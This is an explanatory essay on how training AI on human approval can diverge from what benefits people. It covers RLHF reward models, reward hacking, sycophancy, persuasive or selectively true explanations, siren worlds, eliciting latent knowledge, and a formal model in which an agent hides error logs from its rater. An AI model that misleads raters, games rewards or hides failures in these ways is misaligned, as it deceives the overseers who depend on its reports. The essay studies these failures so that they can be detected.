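# When people approve of AI answers that do not benefit them

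## How AI systems are trained on human approval, and what approval can miss

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train partly on people's judgements of their answers. Paid workers and ordinary users compare answers or mark them good or bad, and training then makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. Approval means a person's favourable judgement of an answer when they read it, and benefit means how well they fare by acting on it. Approval is useful for training because people often approve of answers that benefit them, but they can also like answers that are wrong, incomplete or bad for them.

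*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger et al., 2024) describes such a case. A 63-year-old man began to see double a few days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist he contacted called the symptom a harmless after-effect and told him to see a doctor or go to an emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation. The answer was yes, with medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation listed as possible causes. It recommended telling his physician and added that the problem goes away by itself in most cases. Relieved, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital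 diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke.

He went home after two days without lasting damage. When the doctors discussed it with him, he called the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible". A single case can't show how often this happens, and the chatbot was not solely to blame, since the specialist had also been reassuring and the man's question left out the word "stroke". When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the disturbance could be a stroke, ChatGPT answered that it could and warned against delaying care. The model is also several generations old. But the man liked an answer that helped keep him away from a hospital when he needed one, and if he had clicked thumbs-up, the click would have counted as evidence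 that the answer was good.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides it into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the assistant against the reward model.

The feedback usually comes as comparisons. The assistant produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, meaning anyone whose judgement feeds into training or evaluation, picks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, showed that people found comparisons easier to give than scores in some domains, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people prefer.

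The same paper explains why a reward model is necessary. Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the system does over hundreds or thousands of hours of training, and paying people to supply all those scores would cost far too much. So developers collect a limited set of comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give the usual formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

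P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that A wins; a lead of one point implies about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The comparisons do not record why a rater chose A, so its score goes up in the same way whether it won because it was right or because it was longer or more soothing.

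In the last stage of training, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant. In the variant that Baldo and colleagues use, the assistant writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. One of their training runs has 200 steps with 512 answers each, so the reward model scores roughly 100,000 answers that human raters would otherwise have to score.

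### The place of human ratings in 2026

Developers no longer rely only on RLHF. In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on the code, and these verifiable rewards are now standard, according to Baldo and colleagues. They also remain reliable under much longer optimisation than reward models that predict preferences. Where no program can check the answer, developers have other substitutes for human raters. One is AI feedback, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as replacing people's preference labels with AI-generated ones. Another is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses an answer against each criterion and combines the results into a score, so the training signal depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)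 points out. Some companies also write long specifications of how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its specification, called the constitution, at several stages of training, and has its model Claude produce training data from it, including rankings of possible responses.

Developers still use human preferences to train AI systems. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where rewards are not verifiable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the later stages of training aim at the constitution's values, and also mentions crowd workers who help by "preference selection". The reinforcement learning for Grok 4.6 used both "human and synthetic reward signals", according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). In *Who's in Charge?*, a study largely by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026)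 write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" after the initial training on text.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how large a role human approval plays in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what its reward signals measure (whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written specification, and whether users like them) and stresses that their weighting shapes the result, but does not give the weights. Ratings can also influence training indirectly. OpenAI has derived written rubrics from reward models trained on people's preferences, some from a population similar to ChatGPT's users and some from experts on the company's policies, and these rubrics may repeat the raters' mistakes. Approval also helps determine which model OpenAI releases, because the company tests candidate models with a small number of users and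 looks at their thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences.

Human ratings probably carry less direct weight in training than they used to, especially in mathematics and code. Their weight has fallen less for advice, counselling and creative writing, where nobody can run a test on the answer. Baldo and colleagues defend preference models for these tasks because a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include.

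### What we want, what people rate, and what the reward model predicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people often lump together as "human feedback". R* is what we actually want from the answer, for example that a program works. Measuring it usually requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. R^human is the rating a person gives under time pressure. R^train is the score used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of R^human. It reflects the raters' weaknesses and also has errors of its own.

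Training raises R^train, but it raises R* only to the extent that the two remain linked. Goodhart's law says that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. In a recent example, Baldo and colleagues trained a model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The score from the reward model kept rising, but the trained model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of the run. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The two scores in the counselling experiment clearly diverged, although a benchmark score is only an estimate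 of quality and no patients took part in the test.

A model that writes galactic stories exploits the gap between R^train, the reward model's score, and R^human, the raters' own judgement. This failure is milder because anyone who reads a handful of the stories will notice and can throw them out. The more serious failure exploits the gap between R^human and R*, the answer's true quality. If raters are susceptible to rhetoric, the reward model will probably score rhetoric highly, and a model that learns to argue well for wrong answers will then score higher on both R^train and R^human. Wen and colleagues think this exploitation is harder for a model to learn, because training exposes it to the reward model's scores and not to the human judgements themselves. They also think it is more harmful, because it convinces the people who should reject the answer.

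### Four yardsticks of benefit

Researchers have used or proposed several measures of "what we truly want". The simplest is correctness, meaning that the answer matches a key or the program passes its tests. Another is a score for what happens when somebody acts on the answer, such as whether a shopper ends up with a product that meets their needs. In a hindsight rating, the person rates the answer again after seeing what came of following the advice. The most demanding measure is the judgement the person would reach after full reflection, with the relevant facts, enough time, and a clear view of their own values, but nobody can observe that directly. Sharma and colleagues instead define disempowerment, the extent to which an interaction makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

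These measures can give very different results, as in the case of the man with double vision. The answer he received does fairly well on correctness, because visual disturbances can follow the procedure. It also does well on outcome if the score counts only his condition on discharge, which was good by luck, but it does badly if the score counts the delay or the risk he ran. He rated the answer favourably in hindsight. It clearly fails only on reflection, since a man who already feared a stroke would presumably, after thinking it through, have wanted to be told to get examined at once.

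Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages drafted by an AI and later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". A sender could feel this way even if the message contained no factual error and got the reply they hoped for. People's later judgments can therefore reveal problems that a check for factual errors would miss. But these judgments can also miss problems, because people seldom see what would have happened had they received a different answer, and someone who never discovers an error has no reason to lower the rating.

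### Why approval misses benefit

People who rate AI answers have little time. According to Wen and colleagues, they often take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. Slower rating would help, but it would cost more.

Giving people more time to judge an answer does not give them knowledge they lack. Patients may not know which of their symptoms matter, as Saenger and colleagues note, so they cannot tell when an answer has missed the important one. Hiring experts only partly solves this problem. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly with one another when rating AI responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

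A rater also sees the answer but not what the model left out, and often can't see the sources or the intermediate steps either. The answer that the man at home read listed three mostly benign causes and didn't mention stroke, but it contained no false statement for him to object to.

People rate an answer when they read it, before they experience its consequences. Sharma and colleagues observe that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so optimising for these preferences may not serve users' long-term interests.

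Finally, people like agreement, so human ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less truthful or its advice worse. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". A rater with ample time, full knowledge and a clear view may still prefer the pleasant answer, so better working conditions for raters would do less to remove this cause than the others.

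### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 90% of the right answers (45) and 40% of the wrong ones (20), so the approval rate is 65%. Of the 65 approved answers, 45 are right, or 69%, so a person who acts only on answers they approve of does better than one who acts on every answer.

Now suppose that training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing without changing its accuracy. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge to be right, rises from 40% to 65%. Wen and colleagues measured increases about this large in a reading task. Out of every 100 answers, raters now approve 45 right ones and 32.5 wrong ones. Approval has risen to 77.5%, but only 58% of the approved answers are right.

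A model that had really improved could produce the same approval figure. If the false positive rate had stayed at 40% and the model had learned to get 75 questions right, raters would approve 67.5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for the same total of 77.5.

| | Before training | Wrong answers more convincing | More answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% | 40% |
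| Approval | 65% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Wrong answers approved per 100 | 20 | 32.5 | 10 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 69% | 58% | 87% |

Persuasiveness is not harmful in itself. Suppose training had made only the right answers more convincing, so that raters approved all 50 of them and still 20 of the wrong ones. Approval would be 70%, and the share of approved answers that are right would rise slightly to 71%. But a developer who tracks only approval sees the same 77.5% whether the model has become more accurate or its errors have become harder to spot. To tell which has happened, the developer needs a sample of answers whose correctness has been established by some means other than rater approval.

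## Why answers judged good and understandable can still mislead

Raters often judge AI answers in a hurry and without the relevant knowledge, so an obvious remedy is to give them a detailed explanation first. In *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined this idea by contrasting two definitions of a good action. Under the first, an action is good to the extent that a person would judge it good "after hearing a detailed explanation assessing its advantages, disadvantages, and alternatives". Under the second, the person would make that judgment "after an extensive and idealized process of reflection".

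Christiano considers the reflection definition useful for thinking about the problem, but the explanation definition is much easier to use. An AI writes the explanation, a person reads and judges it, and developers train on that judgment.

The problem is how the AI selects its explanations. Christiano assumes that developers train it to give compelling ones, with no separate reward for honesty or helpfulness, so it presents every action with the most persuasive case it can find. Suppose a reader who saw only plain descriptions would rate a good plan 8 out of 10 and a bad plan 3. If the most persuasive case for each raises the good plan to 9 and the bad plan to 9.5, the reader will choose the bad plan, and it will count as the better one under the explanation definition.

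Christiano treats it as an open question whether explanations can be good enough to prevent this. They would have to teach the reader unfamiliar concepts and cover the alternatives and the evidence against the conclusion. Different AIs with different goals could write different parts. The worry depends on the premise that readers would find the case for some bad actions at least as compelling as the case for the good ones. If careful readers could always recognize the flaws in the case for a bad action, training an AI to be persuasive would also train it to be truthful.

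### Experts who do not care about their client

Christiano's main illustration is a consumer who must choose financial products and can ask finance professionals for help. The professionals care about neither the consumer nor the truth. The consumer has little time, and the subject requires background knowledge and difficult reasoning, but the consumer wants to decide nearly as well as the professionals would if they cared. The consumer controls only what the professionals get paid for, much as developers control what they reward in training.

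If the consumer pays for the most convincing recommendation, the professionals will recommend whatever is easiest to sell. Christiano mentions a classical alternative, in which a second professional argues against the recommendation and the consumer pays whoever was more persuasive. AI researchers call this kind of arrangement debate. It helps only if the consumer can recognise a good rebuttal. A true objection about how a product's fees compound may be harder to follow than a fluent but wrong reply, in which case the consumer pays the wrong professional.

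The Arbital essay also proposes testing such arrangements on people. A few experts would spend two to eight hours trying to persuade a judge who doesn't know their field, and the researchers would compare the judge's conclusions with the experts' own. Christiano warns that good results might not carry over to AI. Human experts may stick to the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would help them persuade the judge, and they may not be very good at deception. AI systems may also reason in ways much more alien to the judge. Success with people would therefore be only partly reassuring about AI, although failure would be a bad sign.

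### True statements that mislead, and false ones that help

Banning false statements would not solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017) that getting the truth out of an AI is conceptually easier than giving a person genuine understanding, because one can have the AI report some formal property of its model of the world.

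A true report can mislead by leaving out something important. An AI might correctly state that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. A true report can also be incomprehensible. Armstrong's example is a prediction that links the ratios of several proteins to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which would mean nothing to a layman and little to an expert. The two problems can occur together. If researchers have a formal definition of "humans have cancer" but not of "humans are still alive", they can establish that a plan will end cancer but not whether anyone will survive it.

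The cancer statement misleads because listeners fill in what it leaves out. They assume the patients live, since a speaker who knew otherwise would normally say so. ChatGPT's list of causes misled the man with double vision in a similar way. Listeners would be safer if they asked about every possible side effect, but they can ask only about the dangers they think of.

Armstrong also raises the opposite possibility. People are prone to optimism, pessimism and confirmation bias, so he asks whether an AI should give them inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. Suppose a patient mentally halves every medical risk, and the true risk of a complication is 20%. If the AI reports 20%, the patient believes 10%, but if it reports 40%, the patient believes the correct figure. Armstrong leaves the question open and notes the difficulty of measuring an "accurate impression".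 Reporting the false figure also works only if the AI knows the patient's bias precisely. Anyone who takes the 40% at face value, whether the patient or a relative the patient repeats it to, ends up further from the truth than if the AI had reported 20%.

### Accurate explanations and good choices

People make both good and bad choices after accurate explanations, and after inaccurate ones too. Suppose a consumer needs their savings in a year to buy a home. With all the facts and time to reflect, they would keep the money in an insured savings account rather than a share fund.

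| | Consumer keeps the savings account (good choice) | Consumer buys the share fund (bad choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanation | Shares can lose a third of their value within a year, and you need the money in a year. | Over the past 30 years, shares have earned more than savings accounts. |
| Inaccurate explanation | This fund loses money every year. | This fund cannot lose money. |

All four explanations are short and easy to understand, so a clarity rating would not distinguish between them. A fact-checker would pass the statement about 30 years of returns, which is true but is a good reason to buy shares only for someone who doesn't need the money so soon. An evaluator who looked only at the consumer's choice would pass the false claim that the fund loses money every year. That claim could do harm later if the consumer still believes it when deciding where to keep a pension for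 40 years. To find out whether an explanation helped, evaluators therefore need to measure at least its accuracy and the consumer's choice.

The table also assumes that the consumer already knows what they want. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) gives an example in which this assumption gradually stops holding. (Corrigibility here roughly means helping the user and keeping them in control.) An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He has no time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by placing flattering photos of one grandnephew on top, even though every photo is genuine. A better valet would pick a representative selection, or ask which qualities matter to the billionaire and choose photos that bear on them.

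Suppose the billionaire wants to leave the money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet can draw his attention to administrative costs, to animals or to people near home. Each of these considerations fits the billionaire's existing values, and each could lead him to a different choice that he would later endorse. The valet's explanation then helps create the preferences that would determine whether it led to a good choice.

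Christiano replied that a user could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation, then ask related follow-up questions. An AI that was steering the user would have to keep a growing number of lies consistent, and the user would probably notice a contradiction. Armstrong answered that truthful answers can easily mislead people. An AI could reply that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, which "wouldn't even be a lie".

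Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a case without any bad intent. An AI offers to discuss a moral question and answers everything honestly, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument. It also works hard to make its arguments understandable, which makes them very convincing, and the user is persuaded of something wrong. Christiano was aiming for an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and he accepted that moral errors like this could still happen. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes the underlying problem of drawing a principled line between good counsel and manipulation as still unsolved.

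This matters more when a person's preferences are less settled. The man with double vision wanted to avoid a stroke, and no reasonable explanation would have changed that. Someone choosing a charity or a career may not have a preference that firm.

### An exam for the listener

Armstrong proposes measuring understanding by what listeners can do afterwards. In an earlier version, one AI had to pass facts to another through a person, in the hope that the person would have to understand them. But people can pass on a message they don't understand. In the 2017 version, the person sits an exam, and the AI earns its reward when the person answers correctly.

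If the exam had only a few questions, the AI could have the person memorise the answers. The exam therefore asks one question drawn at random from a very large number N, since nobody could answer them all. Suppose N is a million and the person has memorised 1,000 answers. If they guess whenever they haven't memorised the answer, they have a 50.05% chance of being right, barely better than a coin toss. To do well, they need a way to work out answers they have not seen.

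Questions with exact formal definitions tend to be unreadable, like the one about proteins and the Earth's orbit. Armstrong therefore adds a second AI to put the questions into ordinary language, and compares it to an exam invigilator who clarifies the question sheet. In the procedure below, the tutor is the AI that teaches the person.

1. The tutor and the invigilator start with the same beliefs about the subject, a probability distribution P.
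2. The designers select a very large number of yes-or-no questions that are close to 50-50 according to P. For every question, they also include its negation.
3. The tutor receives new evidence and updates its beliefs to P′. It then talks with the person and tries to convey P′.
4. The designers draw one question at random. The invigilator, which knows only P and has had no contact with the person, writes an explanation of the question.
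5. The person answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

Each restriction blocks a way of passing without understanding. If 99% of the correct answers were "no", the tutor could advise the person to say "no" every time. Including the negations makes that advice right exactly half the time. The questions are close to 50-50 under P, so the shared background knowledge helps little, while even slight new evidence can tip the answer. The invigilator must not know P′, or it could give the answer away in its explanation. It must also be kept away from the person, because in a long conversation it could extract what the tutor had taught and work out the answer itself.

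Running the exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong makes it a surprise test with a small probability ε. The tutor cannot predict which conversations will end in an exam, so it has to prepare the person every time. If ε is one in a thousand, the tutor's expected reward is a thousand times smaller, but the explanation that gives the person the best chance of passing still has the highest expected reward. This works only if nothing else rewards the tutor. If users also rated every conversation and the ratings counted towards its training, approval could easily outweigh the occasional exam.

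The exam rewards correct beliefs, whether or not the tutor's statements were true. If the true risk is 20%, a tutor that told the patient who halves every risk that it was 40% would do better on questions about that risk than one that told the truth. In that respect, the scheme allows the helpful inaccuracy that Armstrong asked about.

### Objections to the exam

Several commenters doubted that passing the exam requires understanding. One thought the tutor could compress all the answers into something like a zip file and load it into the person's memory. Armstrong replied that the file would have to run on a human mind, and that understanding helps people run things like that.

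Another commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* gave a more specific version of the idea, in which the tutor has the person memorise a short code as objects in a "memory palace", an imagined building used as a memory aid. The invigilator then translates the question about proteins into something like whether the third object in the palace has a warm colour. The person answers correctly without having learned anything about proteins. Armstrong conceded that this could work if a person does better with a memory palace than with real understanding. He considered the trick brittle, because both AIs have to know the exact code, and suggested that designers could break it by making the AIs less certain about each other. He said the "big unknown" was whether memorised data would beat something like real understanding with a billion or more questions.

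Other objections concern the questions. A commenter pointed out that most differences between P and P′ may not interest people, so a person could pass while missing the few that matter. Armstrong agreed this was a problem. A follow-up comment suggested a third AI that would write questions the tutor can answer and the person gets wrong, but noted that this would probably need adjusting, since the exam questions should be hard but not impossible. A commenter also doubted that suitable questions exist. They must be easy for a machine to generate in huge numbers and unreadable at first, but a translator must be able to make them readable. The commenter could think only of cases such as whether the 2,356th parameter of some physical system will exceed 21.783 after a certain time.

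The problem with the questions seems more serious, because it allows the failure in the cancer example to happen again. If nobody can formally define "humans are still alive", the exam can't include a question about it. Even with a definition, the 50-50 rule may exclude the question, because human extinction would presumably have looked very unlikely under P. A person could then pass an exam on the cancer strategy without learning that it kills everyone.

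One commenter also worried that the two AIs must share a starting point and differ only by a known piece of evidence. Designers could use an earlier copy of the tutor as the invigilator, but this fails if the tutor processed the evidence before it learned other things that P should include. Armstrong thought this problem less troubling because the scheme at least describes what to aim for. The scheme also seems to assume a separate safeguard against the tutor altering the person's mind in harmful ways to get the right answers.

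### Searching hard for what looks good

Both the persuasive explanation and the memory palace come from a search for whatever passes a test. Armstrong discussed such searches in general in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines a malicious superintelligent AI that can only propose future worlds for people to inspect and plans for creating the ones they approve. The AI would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors will not find it. It could do this because the inspectors' criteria, including all their follow-up checks, are far simpler than a whole world.

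Armstrong then considers the case without an AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search through possible worlds will eventually find them. Worlds that look good because they are good might well outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra effort. But the search would also find what he calls marketing worlds, the possible worlds that best impress an inspector. These could still be terrible, even though nobody designed them to conceal anything. A happy world may impress an inspector less, because its people don't go around announcing their happiness in case somebody is watching.

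The same argument applies to AI answers. Suppose one answer in 100 is excellent and gets a rating of 9 out of 10, one in 10,000 is harmful and gets a 10, and the rest score lower. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the top-rated one has about a 1% chance of choosing a harmful answer. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 answers and to over 99.9% with 100,000. If the developer instead picks at random among the answers rated 9 or higher, the chance is only about 1%, even with 100,000 answers.

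Armstrong recommends either satisficing in this way, by choosing at random among acceptable options, or limiting the search. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to about 33 million possible worlds, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. But a search can also be too small, since a thousand random worlds would probably include neither a marketing world nor a good one.

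The argument depends on harmful options being both rare and rated highest, and commenters questioned both conditions. One suggested that harmful options might be common. An AI whose developers had almost succeeded in making it friendly could produce worlds that only look fine, and such AIs may be more likely than truly friendly ones. Satisficing would then fail. In the numerical example, if harmful answers were as common as excellent ones, a random pick among the highly rated answers would be harmful half the time. Training on approval could make harmful answers this common, because it makes highly rated answers more frequent.

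The other objection was that good things tend to come together. An engineer who asks for a fast and efficient car gets an aerodynamic one without asking for it, and a society optimised for education and equality would probably do well in many other ways. Armstrong answered that, with limited resources, the world with the most of one good thing need not have much of another. An AI that is judged only on how the world looks, and that controls how people appear and behave, will give up real liberty whenever that makes the world look freer. The objection seems strongest where being good is the easiest way to look good. That may be true of a program that people use every day, but it is less likely to be true of medical advice that they can't check.

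A commenter later asked whether siren worlds were an argument for modelling our uncertainty and preferences carefully rather than against optimisation itself. Armstrong largely agreed, but still thought some pressure against optimising might be useful.

### Answering truthfully or predicting what people believe

An AI might also have the relevant information and fail to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many moving parts that people cannot follow the AI's plans. They judge each plan by the video the AI predicts the camera will record, and the AI carries out the plan with the best-looking video. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good.

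More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find ways around them. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. An AI that can predict what a hacked camera will show must represent the hacking in some form, so the information should be available. They consider adding a question-answering component, called a "reporter", to the model and training it on simple situations where people are sure of the answers.

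The reporter could learn to be a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts the model's information into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator searches the points until it finds the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple training situations people's beliefs are correct, so both give the same answers and get the same score. When somebody hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers a contest for solutions, describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator gives the same answers in both.

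When the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that even one wrong label fits the rule "tell what the questioner thinks is true" better than the rule "tell the truth". Real raters make far more than one mistake. In the earlier worked example, the raters misjudged 25 answers out of 100 before training. A model that correctly judged which answers were right would disagree with the raters on all 25, so training on their verdicts would favour a model that predicted those verdicts perfectly.

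In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives another reason why answers people accept may mislead them. An AI that makes money for its owner may already have to predict what people will do, and it could reuse that ability to predict which answers they will accept. Translating its own information into ordinary language might require a new ability. But honest reporting may be simple and natural to learn, and Christiano found that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect some way of training for it to succeed.

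Better training data helps only up to a point. An expert operator could stage thefts that would fool any observer, then label them correctly. Training on these examples would penalise a reporter that simulates ordinary observers. But as Astral Codex Ten recounts, the reporter could still learn to simulate the operator, and would then fail on tricks she had not thought of. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating a fact takes less computation than simulating a person. But if the AI models the world atom by atom, translation may be more complicated than simulation. Christiano and colleagues found no fully satisfactory solution. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or that it will only appear to stay there.

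Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible way it could fail. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce a human simulator, and say it isn't obvious which kind of reporter it would produce. The problem also arises only when the AI has information that its raters lack. If the AI has also missed the theft, even a perfect translator will report that the diamond is safe.

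Other researchers want to change what AI systems are built to do. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Yoshua Bengio argues for a "Scientist AI" that models what is true and does not try to please people. This would remove one incentive to tell users what they already believe. But the system would still have to choose which truths to mention and how to phrase them, so its users could be misled, like the people who hear only that cancer will decline.

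## A formal model of raters who cannot see everything

The diamond vault is a thought experiment, but a simulated robot had already fooled its raters in a similar way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a robot to grasp a ball by having raters compare video clips of it. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

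More time or expertise would hardly have helped these raters, because the clip did not show how far the hand was from the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem alone mathematically. The rater in the model has the time and skill to judge anything they can see, but sees only part of what happened. People who use AI agents are often in this position, since the agent browses websites and runs software commands out of their sight.

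### What happened and what the rater believes

The model uses these symbols:

- s is a run, meaning everything that happened during one attempt at the task, as a sequence of states.
- G(s) is the return, the total value of the run to the rater. It is the sum of the values of the states.
- O(s) is what the rater observes of the run. Different runs can look the same.
- B(s′ | o) is the probability that a rater who has observed o assigns to the run s′.
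- π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and P^π(s) is the probability that this policy produces the run s.

The return that the rater believes the agent earned is an average over all the runs that might lie behind the observation:

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0. If the misleading clip leaves the rater 90% sure of a grasp, then G_obs is 9 although G is 0. If the white lines lower that belief to 5%, G_obs falls to 0.5.

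Averaging over the runs a policy produces gives two scores for the policy:

J(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) · G(s) and J_obs(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) · G_obs(s).

J measures benefit, and J_obs measures approval. They correspond to the averages of Wen and colleagues' R* and R^human.

When the rater compares two runs, the probability of preferring s to s′ is σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and β is positive and measures how consistently the rater picks the option they value more. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model can recover the differences in G_obs from these probabilities. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats them as differences in G. If the same run always looks the same to the rater, RLHF therefore learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the agent to maximise J_obs. The reward model in this analysis predicts the rater perfectly,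 so every failure that follows comes from the rater's limited view.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can err in either direction. The overestimation error of a run is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Writing Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

In the earlier example of 100 answers, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Before training, Ē⁺ was 0.20 and Ē⁻ was 0.05, so approval exceeded benefit by 0.15. Once the wrong answers became more convincing, the gap grew to 0.275. Lang's blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that when answers are simply right or wrong, the false positive rate is Ē⁺ divided by the share of wrong answers.

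Now compare π*, a policy with the highest true return, with a policy that has the highest rating. Assume that neither is best on both scores. Switching from π* to the best-rated policy then raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap between them grows. By the equation, the gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. This is the whole proof that the best-rated policy must show at least one of two failures relative to π*:

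- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so the policy gains approval by looking better than it is.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻ and J are both lower, so the rater underestimates the policy less, but its true return has fallen.

Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, which can occur without a false belief, to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The adviser ends up with more accurate information, but the student gets less useful advice.

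Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as a bound. A worse policy can get the top rating only if the rater's errors favour it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true returns. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much benefit is lost, which depends on the task and the rater's beliefs.

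### An agent that can hide its error messages

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, install CUDA (software for running computations on a graphics card) with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only a log file, where a successful installation appears with either method.

The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers plus CUDA are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total down to −4 if the log shows the error. If the agent hides the error, a penalty r, here set to 1, lowers the total to −5.

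When the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The rater values this log at (1 − h) · 1 + h · (−5) = 1 − 6h. The table shows each policy's average return and its ratings from a trusting rater (h = 10%) and a suspicious one (h = 90%), with the best policy in each column in bold.

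| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after the drivers | True return | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, errors logged | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | **5.7** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | **1.0** | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Install, errors hidden | −3.4 | **1.5** | −2.9 |

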